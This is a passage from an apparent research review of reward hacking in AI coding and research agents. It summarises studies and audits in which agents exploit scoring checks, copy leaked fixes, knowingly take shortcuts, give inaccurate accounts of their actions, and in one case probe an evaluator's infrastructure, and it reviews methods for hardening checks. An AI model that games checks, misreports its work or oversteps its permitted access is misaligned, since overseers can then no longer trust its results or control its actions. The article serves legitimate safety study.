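The direction of this trend is more reliable than its exact size. The abstract describes the two figures as the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the difference between how often the visible score improved and how often the real score did. The paper also reports a reward-hacking rate of 78.5% for the standard 100-step search and doesn't explain why this is higher than 57.8%.

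The label is also very broad. Some kernels did contain exploits, such as switching off the calculations that training needs or working only for the tested input sizes. But a genuine improvement can fail the same test, and so could count as reward hacking. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, and small variations in timing could hide that.

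The rise from 26.4% to 57.8% could therefore have occurred even if the later steps were wasted but did not lower real performance. More tasks showed a visible gain as the search continued, but real gains did not keep pace. This is evidence for the weak form of Goodhart's law and leaves the strong form open.

The researchers also tried a self-critique step they call retrospection. The model read the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included the warning. The score and the tests stayed the same. The table gives the resulting rates of reward hacking, averaged over the three models. The algorithm tasks are ten scheduling, packing and similar problems from ALE-Bench. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden score used the full set.

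| When the model reviewed the search | GPU tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reward hacking was 17 points lower when 15% of steps were reviewed but no lower at 10% or 20%, so that result may well be chance. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since that is when an exploit would first raise the score. It gave the best result on the GPU tasks but by far the worst on the algorithm tasks.

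One possible reason is that a GPU exploit often leaves a recognisable trace in the code, while overfitting an algorithm to a few test cases looks like ordinary tuning. The paper concludes that self-critique has limited power while the search still rewards the visible score.

### Wider search guided by judged progress

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* widened the search within a single attempt. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a stronger model chose which one to run. The agent was tested on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which it had to complete from a command line. The stronger model received the task, everything done so far and the candidate actions. It was instructed to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress, and to mark down actions that repeated a failure or submitted the work too early.

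The pass rate of the smaller generator, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. The larger one, K2-Horizon-375B, rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates but reached only 76.7% with eight. The paper summarises the gains as 5–10%. Its counts of passing attempts imply gains of about 5 to 11 percentage points for Qwen, depending on the selector, and 3 to 5 for K2-Horizon. Each attempt used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens.

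The selector helped the agent correct errors as well as work faster. In one task, Qwen had to make an old package work with a new version of a numerical library, and one of the package's tests was still failing. In all eight candidates, Qwen called the failure unrelated to the task, and in five it went back to checking things that already worked. The selector chose one that read the failing code, and the attempt eventually passed. Without the selector, three of four attempts on this task submitted work that failed the package's tests. Across all tasks, selection shortened attempts by about 40–50%, partly because the agent spent fewer turns repeating failed commands.

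Judgements of progress can also mislead. In a task to merge user data, five of the eight candidates wrote a script that followed the required format but did not run it. The selector picked a candidate whose script used the wrong labels, because that candidate ran its code straight away. It later approved the finished work because the agent's own check passed, but that check contained the same wrong labels. The attempt failed, although the agent had passed this task every time without a selector.

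Exploits were rare with or without the selector. A judge model flagged 4 of 430 passing attempts without it (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with it (0.7%). Nine of those 13 came from searches with four candidates and four from searches with eight, with no sign that exploits increased as the search widened. In one exploit, on an ambiguous task, the selector itself chose an action that looked for the benchmark's source code, then further actions that downloaded and read the reference solution.

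The audit's judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selector models, so it might miss the same exploits that this selector is most likely to approve. The similar numbers of flagged attempts for the two selectors (seven for Kimi-K3 and six for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) give no sign of this problem. The judge also read only passing attempts, so these figures exclude exploits that agents tried without success.

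### Agents selected on hidden scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one search running inside another. In the inner search, an agent used visible scores to improve code for a range of research tasks. The outer search rewrote the agent, changing how it chose candidates, what it remembered and what its prompts contained. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on hidden data. Over eight days, the outer search proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

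The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which had not been used to select the agents. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the final agent, from step 85. A production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 39%. All the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the improvement came from the code around the model.

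This result and the rise from 26.4% to 57.8% can both hold, although they look like opposites, because the two studies tested different kinds of repetition. In the workshop paper, one agent searched for longer. Srikanth and colleagues gave every agent the same 20 steps on each kernel and compared successive designs of the agent. Reward hacking could still grow over a long run of even the final agent, since they did not test that agent on kernels beyond 20 steps.

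The evidence for the fall is also limited. The rates are based on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations. All the agents come from a single run of the outer search. The company behind the study, Weco AI, develops the agents it tested.

The researchers also don't know which rewrites caused the change. In every prompt for writing code, the final agent included a fixed reminder that the model would be scored on hidden data and should prefer robust solutions. If that reminder caused most of the change, the result is closer to the effect of stricter instructions than to a general benefit of self-improvement. Another addition, a rule meant to avoid choosing a candidate with a lucky score, cannot explain the change, because it never altered the choice when the researchers replayed it on their benchmark runs.

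The final agent also wrote a small patch for one task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited it. However, the repair probably also raised the agent's grade, so an agent seeking only a higher grade would have had reason to make it too.

### Different measures of false success

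The four studies use different definitions, and this alone accounts for much of the distance between their figures:

| Study | What increased | What guided the choice | What counted against the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, SpecBench | Search steps | Visible tests, or simply the latest version | Hidden-test gap | Gap persisted, and grew in several settings |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Steps, from 10 to 100 | Visible speed | Faster kernel, but no faster training | 26.4% to 57.8% |
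| *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* | Actions to choose from, from one to eight | Judged progress | Cheating in an attempt that passed | 0.9% without selection, 0.7% with it |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Redesigns of the agent | Hidden scores | Over half the speed-up lost in training, or a crash | 55% to 32% |

The 0.7% rate counts only cheating, while the first two measures also include honest mistakes, overfitting and improvements too small to matter. A judge looking only for deliberate exploits in SpecBench would probably have reported a low rate too.

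Terminal-Bench offers a rough equivalent of the broader measures. Agents submit work as finished and hidden tests then check it, so a wrong submission is a false success. The share of Qwen's attempts that ended in a wrong submission fell from 44.9% without selection to 38.5% with four candidates and 34.6% with eight. For K2-Horizon, it stayed at about 20%. Wider search did not increase false successes here even on the broader measure, so a real disagreement with the first two studies remains.

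### Selecting by score or by judged progress

The selector in the turn-level study never saw a test score, which could explain why it did not steer the agent towards exploits. Selecting by visible score leads to the lookup table. If a judge read the code and was asked which program makes genuine progress on writing a compiler, it would have a good chance of rejecting the table.

SpecBench partly tests this explanation. Its Linear search doesn't select by score, since it always continues from the latest version. If selection by score caused most of the gap, Linear should have a much smaller gap than the other methods, but for Claude Code it was about the same. The agent reads the visible tests and works to pass them whatever the search program does, so changing the selector removes only part of the pressure to pass them.

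Even so, a long run's results may owe more to selection among candidates than its length suggests. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent repeatedly form, test and revise hypotheses to invent algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. Seven of ten versions of this loop did no better than drawing separate one-shot solutions from the same model and choosing among them. On held-out data, the best loop result and the best one-shot solution differed by less than 0.002. If other tasks behave like this one, the results of a long search, good and bad, depend largely on the rule for choosing candidates.

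None of the four studies ran the decisive experiment, which would keep the agent and tasks the same and change only whether selection uses visible scores or judged progress. The turn-level study also selected single actions, while the other three selected finished programs or agents, so the evidence for selecting by judged progress is still mostly indirect.

### Keeping the selection score from the agent

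There is better evidence for separating the score that the agent works towards from the score that decides what to keep. In the self-improvement study, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the visible score but failed on the hidden one. A search that selected on visible scores would have preferred them to the current agent. The hidden scores were noisy too, so some of these rewrites may have been rejected by chance, but a quarter is a large share of rejections to depend on which score was used.

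*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) used a similar separation in a system that competes in machine-learning contests. The agent trained on 80% of the labelled data and received only a score on another 10%. The system used the last 10% to choose which solution to submit. On average, it beat 81.5% of human competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Earlier systems had stalled or declined within a day. A long run therefore need not end in overfitting, although the gain from two more days was small.

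Hambardzumyan and colleagues nonetheless doubt that earlier agents had memorised their test data. Based on their experiments, they attribute the apparent overfitting to noisy evaluation, such as bugs that inflated scores or random data splits that differed between candidates. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that choosing by validation score lost more performance when separate runs shared little information. It suggests, but did not test, that this may be because each run designed its own validation test, so the scores were not comparable. Under both explanations, the search keeps candidates whose scores are too high by luck or error, so a consistent evaluation would help even if no agent cheated.

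Knowing about a hidden score can change what an agent does. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents ran the same unsupervised loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One avoided narrow solutions even when that lowered its score. The other raised its score as far as it could and memorised the rows that determined it. Each agent behaved consistently in all its runs. The memorising stopped after the researchers added one paragraph disclosing that they had held back some data. This makes it more plausible that the reminder in the final agent's prompts caused some of the fall in reward hacking on kernels.

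Hiding data from the search protects only against problems that the data can reveal. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), another search over agent designs, some designs had details of the search tasks written into them. One assumed that every security flaw was the same kind of memory error, reached through the same text-decoding code. New tasks would expose that, but fresh data for the same tasks might not. To guard against this, Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

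That precaution was necessary because the outer search received the hidden score of each rewrite before proposing the next. Over 99 proposals, it could have overfitted to those scores in the way that Dwork and colleagues describe. The tests on new benchmarks suggest that it mostly did not.

### How easily a task can be exploited

Tasks also differ in how much the score can improve without progress toward the goal. In the workshop paper, the same models with the same search method produced false gains much more often on GPU tasks than on algorithm tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of false gains on the GPU tasks and the lowest on the algorithm tasks, and the reverse was true of GPT-5.1-Codex. The figures for the algorithm tasks are very uncertain, but they don't support the idea that each model has a fixed tendency to exploit its score.

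Terminal-Bench offered few opportunities for exploits, and few appeared even without a selector, so an increase with the number of candidates would be hard to detect. The lack of an increase is reassuring for tasks with hidden and fairly robust tests, but it is weak evidence about GPU kernels.

Agents can attempt exploits even when none succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents very long software tasks and looked for both attempted and successful exploits. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one run contained an attempt, but no run earned any reward from an exploit. The attempts used only 5–45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. With a weaker check, some of them would presumably have earned reward, and a search that selected by score would have kept them.

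## Experiments on self-review and on better checks

An agent that can find bugs in its code might also notice when it has exploited a check and undo the exploit. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this by asking agents to review their own work, their instructions or each other. Agents often noticed the shortcut and used it anyway. Researchers have had more success searching the check itself for exploits and fixing the flaws they found.

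### Shortcuts hidden in data

Prasad and colleagues built BAITBENCH to measure how often agents take a shortcut that they are free to ignore. The agent receives a table of data, writes a program to predict one column, and keeps revising it to raise its score on a public test until time runs out. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether the improvement is real.

In one task, each source, such as a user or device, contributes several rows and adds its own fixed amount to the target. An agent can estimate these amounts from the training rows and apply them to the public test, where the same sources appear. The hidden test contains only new sources, so the estimates are useless there. In another task, every public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so an agent can copy the answer. Both tasks also contain a real pattern that an agent can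 learn through honest modelling. The labels in the third task are coin flips, so an honest agent would report that there is nothing to learn.

Two judge models classed an average of 57.1% of 1,258 runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the shared-source task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. The rate fell from 70.7% on the smallest datasets to 47.9% on the largest, perhaps because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. The shared-source task did not follow this trend.

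The 57.1% figure includes overfitting as well as deliberate exploits, because the judges also counted ordinary tuning that produced a program good only for the public test. In half of the runs, the prompt just asked for the best score. Estimating a fixed amount for each user is sound practice if the program will later serve the same users, and nobody had told these agents to expect different ones.

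The other half of the runs are better evidence. Their prompt included a rule that an improvement did not count if it appeared to depend on leakage, duplication or overlapping sources. Under this rule, the agent should drop such a method and report the problem. The table gives the reward-hacking rate with and without the rule, and the last column covers hacked runs under both prompts.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule | Hacked runs in which the agent questioned the method's validity |
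|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% | 16.6% |

The rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 points, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, so its low rate is not evidence of good judgement.

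### Knowing about a shortcut and using it anyway

Prasad and colleagues then asked four of the agents to review their own experiments. Each agent had to label every experiment valid, invalid or unsure as it logged it, give a one-line reason, and never keep an experiment it had marked invalid. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, the reward-hacking rate was 55.6% without this step (63 runs) and 56.3% with it (71 runs). With samples this small, a real change of ten points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign of a large drop. In an earlier pilot, an instruction to log experiments seemed to stop cheating altogether, but there were only three runs in each condition.

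Ignorance of the shortcut does not explain this failure. Another judge model read the agents' writing in the 681 runs that both original judges had classed as reward hacking. It found some awareness of the problem in 92.4% of them, though that includes runs with only a general remark about overfitting. In 59.3%, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned the method.

An agent can recognize a shortcut without thinking it wrong. In 42.7% of the hacked runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. It questioned whether the method was valid in only 16.6% of them. Without the rule, an agent could reasonably read the instructions as counting the shortcut as a success.

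Some agents hacked the same task both with and without the rule in the prompt. In these pairs of runs, the agent questioned the method in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% with it, but still submitted a hacked solution. This suggests that agents often recognise the problem with a shortcut and take it anyway. Reminders and requests to reflect mostly repeat what the agent already knows, while the score still favours the shortcut. The self-critique step in the workshop study of GPU kernels also left the score unchanged, and its results were erratic.

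### Why self-review is lenient

Agents may also overrate their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the patches appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a failing one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92% when it rated the patch one turn later. The inflated ratings went mainly to patches that failed.

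The bias depended on whether the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, but moving the work into a new conversation did, much as it did for the essay judge of Pan, He and colleagues.

The agents in BAITBENCH labelled their experiments in the same conversation where they ran them, so their self-review had this weakness. A reviewer with a fresh context would probably be stricter. But Khullar and colleagues studied mostly short interactions, and a stricter review would help only if someone acted on it.

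### Repairing the instructions first

Gallego (2025) got a much better result in *Specification Self-Correction*. The experiment gave five models writing tasks and planted a note in the grading rubric that promised the top score to any text containing a certain irrelevant word. Each model wrote an answer, critiqued it by the rubric, rewrote the rubric, and then answered again using the new version. The word appeared in 59% of first answers and 3.2% of final ones, and writing quality held steady or improved. Simply telling the models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%.

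Gallego also tested two coding agents whose instruction file contained a similar note, such as one asking them to end every text with a question. The rate fell from 69% to zero, but the test covered only eight tasks per agent.

The setting differs from BAITBENCH in ways that favour self-correction. The model could remove the flaw by deleting a sentence from the instructions, whereas a BAITBENCH agent could not edit the data or the scoring program. The model also had permission to rewrite its own specification, and its final answer followed the new version, so it no longer had to resist the flaw once it had removed it.

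It is also unclear how much the models understood. The note in the published writing example was marked as internal and not for release, and the prompt asked for a version of the rubric for use with other models. A model might leave the note out for that reason alone. Gallego acknowledges that flaws in real specifications are subtler than planted ones. In practice, a model allowed to repair its own specification could also make it easier to satisfy. The method looks most useful before a run starts, with a person approving the revised instructions.

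### Teams and the duty to act

Other agents might review the work of an agent that is lenient with itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

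Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 points below a single agent with the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 for two other Claude models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close these gaps, whether the reviewers were fellow programmers, dedicated reviewers or the manager, and even when they were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat.

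Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. This worked well for three of the five models but unevenly for the other two. A safety lead and a safety document written by the manager together brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 17 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole system and discovered the harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether anyone then tried to fix it. As in BAITBENCH, acting on a known problem mattered more than finding it.

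This is only an analogy, because the study measured a trade-off between safety and cost, and no team was exploiting a check. The study also used only Claude models, and on a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly. Still, the result suggests that critique alone may fall short because a reviewer who can only comment leaves the decision with an agent that may already know about the problem. *ImpossibleBench* gave a single agent a similar way to act on what it knew by letting it stop and request human help.

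### Searching for exploits in order to remove them

All of these methods try to change what the agent does while the exploit stays available. Another approach is to remove the exploit by repairing the check. SpecBench's richer tests were one attempt at this, with mixed effects, but they added coverage without a prior search for ways an agent might get round the tests. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) start by finding exploits.

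Their loop has three roles. A *hacker* tries to pass the check without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* reads the record of the attempt and changes the check so that the same exploit fails. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the program keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired check, and the cycle continues until the hacker fails three times in a row or ten iterations have passed.

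Here, searching for exploits is a way to correct errors in the check being revised, because each successful exploit is outside feedback that points to a specific fault. An agent that is good at exploiting weak checks is useful when its job is to report what it finds.

The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To test the repairs against a better attacker, Zhong and colleagues told the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to cheat. The repairs cut its success rate from 76% to 0% on KernelBench, whose tasks share one scoring program, and from 39% to 17% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. The weaker model made up for its lower ability because its hacker could read the check, which the stronger attacker could not, and because fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs. The final KernelBench check that the researchers tested consisted of defences that fixers had developed on 13 other tasks.

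The repairs were less effective against exploits that people had already documented. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had descriptions of these exploits, the repairs lowered its success rate on Terminal-Bench only from 50% to 39%.

### Repairs that reject honest work

Revising a check to block exploits can also make it reject some correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65% after the loop revised the checks.

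The problem was worse on KernelBench, where the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution to save computation. After the fixer's changes, the final check blocked every test attack and still accepted the reference, but it rejected every honest solution that two other models had written. In effect, the repair loop had overfitted to the single reference solution, which was a weak test of its changes. The 0% figure for attacks comes from a version in which one further repair had relaxed the excessive defences, allowing 92–98% of honest solutions to pass.

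The check also did not improve steadily. With the same relaxation applied to earlier versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 2% after two iterations, 61% after five and 0% from the eighth onwards. Stopping after the fifth iteration would have left a check almost as weak as the original.

People also often write checks that are too strict. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of the benchmark, and found that the checks for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. A check that rejects correct work turns a solvable task into one that only an exploit can pass, and the mixed-task model predicts that exploits will accumulate on those tasks.

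### Isolating the check before repairing it

Some checks need a new design before repairs can help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, ran a similar loop of attack and repair on popular agent benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks that already kept the agent well separated from the scoring. Two of these had no known exploit left after three rounds. On others, a repair stopped the original exploit but the next attack succeeded by another route, usually because the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, so the agent could still interfere with the scoring.

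In a follow-up from October 2026, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues therefore first copy only the files that the task asks for into a separate environment and score them there. They then run the loop of hacker and fixer with stricter control over repairs. A reviewer model rejects changes that alter what the task requires, every known honest solution has to pass again, and a solver that has not seen the check has to complete the task from scratch.

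GPT-5.6 Luna, a comparatively weak model, did the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the results when the stronger Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks honestly and when it tried to cheat.

| State of the check | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, check hidden | Attacks that succeed, check readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
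| After 2 iterations | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 iterations | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 iterations | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Isolated, then repaired once | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |

The last row shows a test of whether repeating the cycle of attack and repair helps. Here the hacker collected up to 15 exploits of the isolated check, and the fixer addressed them all in a single repair. The loop did clearly better, because each repair exposed weaknesses that nobody could have found in the original. In one task, the hacker got past several successive versions before the check held. Opus 5, which could read the check, then failed to get past it in three attempts, though it succeeded in all three against the version repaired once.

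Without the stricter controls, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. The process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench have adopted an earlier version of it to audit their tasks.

### The exploits that remain

The last column of the table is the main reason for caution. An attacker that could read the repaired check still succeeded in 40–63% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, depending on the model, and in 44–81% on KernelBench. Coding agents can often read their tests, and need to for debugging. However, these attackers were instructed to cheat, so the figures show what an agent could do if it tried but don't measure how often it would cheat without such instructions.

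With the check hidden, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 17.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If every task had the same 12.1% chance of successful cheating per attempt, that share would have been about 32%. The remaining weaknesses are therefore concentrated in a minority of checks, and an agent that retries on one of those is still likely to cheat successfully.

A repair loop can also stop too early. It ends when its own hacker finds no more exploits, but a better attacker might still find some. In one variant of the June experiment, the hacker could not read the check and the fixers did not share repairs. That loop labelled the KernelBench check robust after two iterations, but Claude Opus 4.7 still cheated successfully in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before any repair. Developers would need to run the loop again as models improve.

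For some tasks, improving the check isn't enough to rule out exploits. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different testing environment, because the current one provides no evidence that a check could use to distinguish honest work from an exploit.

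## What independent evaluators found in frontier agents

Audits of new models provide some evidence of how often agents cheat without being told to. An evaluator gives a strong agent hard tasks, scores the results, and then reads the records of the runs, often with another model's help, to find out how the agent got those results.

Audits usually lack the controls of an experiment. *ImpossibleBench* varied the number of submissions, but evaluators who want to know what an agent can do have little reason to do so, and mostly run every agent under the same limits. Audits cover better agents and longer tasks than most experiments, and they can show how much of an agent's success is genuine. However, they seldom show whether more iterations would have changed the ratio of repairs to exploits.

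### Cheating on tasks longer than a working day

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises it, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. Examples include reimplementing a program, finding security vulnerabilities and making code faster. Agents did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

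One would expect this pattern if agents correct their errors when they get frequent, reliable feedback. But METR did not remove the feedback to see what happened, so the pattern doesn't prove that they do. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that a program can score, so the models may be better at those tasks before the loop begins.

METR and a Secure AI Now newsletter article, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, both report that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating. The figure covers only successful runs, so it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. METR's summary doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentage is. Taken at face value, it means that successes without detected cheating outnumbered the others by about five to one.

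METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The mixed-task model may explain part of this, because an agent that can't succeed honestly keeps working while the exploit is still available.

In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can now complete versions that would take a person weeks. But Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version, using various elaborate methods to extract the grading material from the testing software. That figure includes failed attempts to cheat, so it doesn't show that agents faked most of the long projects. Still, evaluators would have had to read the record of a run on the early version before treating a pass as evidence of honest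 work.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time people need to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

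When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
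|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the agent's time horizon under the first rule and shorter under the second.

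The shortage of very hard tasks makes this worse. METR had already noted in January 2026 that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. If cheating raises the success rate on those few, little evidence remains of the model's limits, and the estimate far exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the set.

All three rules for scoring runs in which the agent cheated are biased. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the agent could have done the work without cheating. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Dropping them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It thought the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, judging from other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

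The spread matters to anyone who reads benchmark gains as evidence of self-correction. A longer time horizon suggests that an agent has become better at repairing its mistakes, because it is unlikely to finish a long task without making any. But GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon varies by a factor of at least 24 depending on which rule is applied to the same runs. Its rank among models is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is longer than Sol's under the first rule but might be far shorter than Sol's under the third.

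Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people has a much smaller effect. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The long-term trend is therefore more certain than any single model's horizon, though the reanalysis did not cover the effect of cheating.

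One of Sol's exploits depended on a loop. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An agent with only one submission could not have used that information in a later version.

METR believes prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR's independence had limits, since OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

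### Attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, an agent has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The agent is supposed to break into the system, but the rules limit which systems and methods it may use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts any step outside those limits as cheating, even if it fails or the model didn't mean to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

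Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability, which would also explain why *ImpossibleBench* and SpecBench found opposite relationships between capability and cheating.

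In the starkest case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task and didn't know that it had no honest solution. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is the behavior one would fear from an agent that keeps trying at an impossible task.

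AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI accepts may sometimes be a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since many models cheated without reasoning about it, and some considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. As in BAITBENCH, asking an agent to review its own run is a poor substitute for checking the run directly.

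These findings are about attempts to cheat, so little can be inferred from them about how many of the models' successes were false. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating inflated those results. They describe the measured rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because the model that screened the runs may have missed some cases. METR's 16% is also a minimum.

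### Coding benchmarks with the leaks closed

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks taken from real changes to open-source software. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better agent loops may not explain all of that rise, because the original fixes are on the public web and an agent with internet access can look them up. Several groups therefore reran agents without that access. This is closer to an experiment than to an ordinary audit, because it changes one feature of the environment and measures the effect on the score.

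Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, had a judge model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Jain reports for the company in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed the history of later changes from the project files and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

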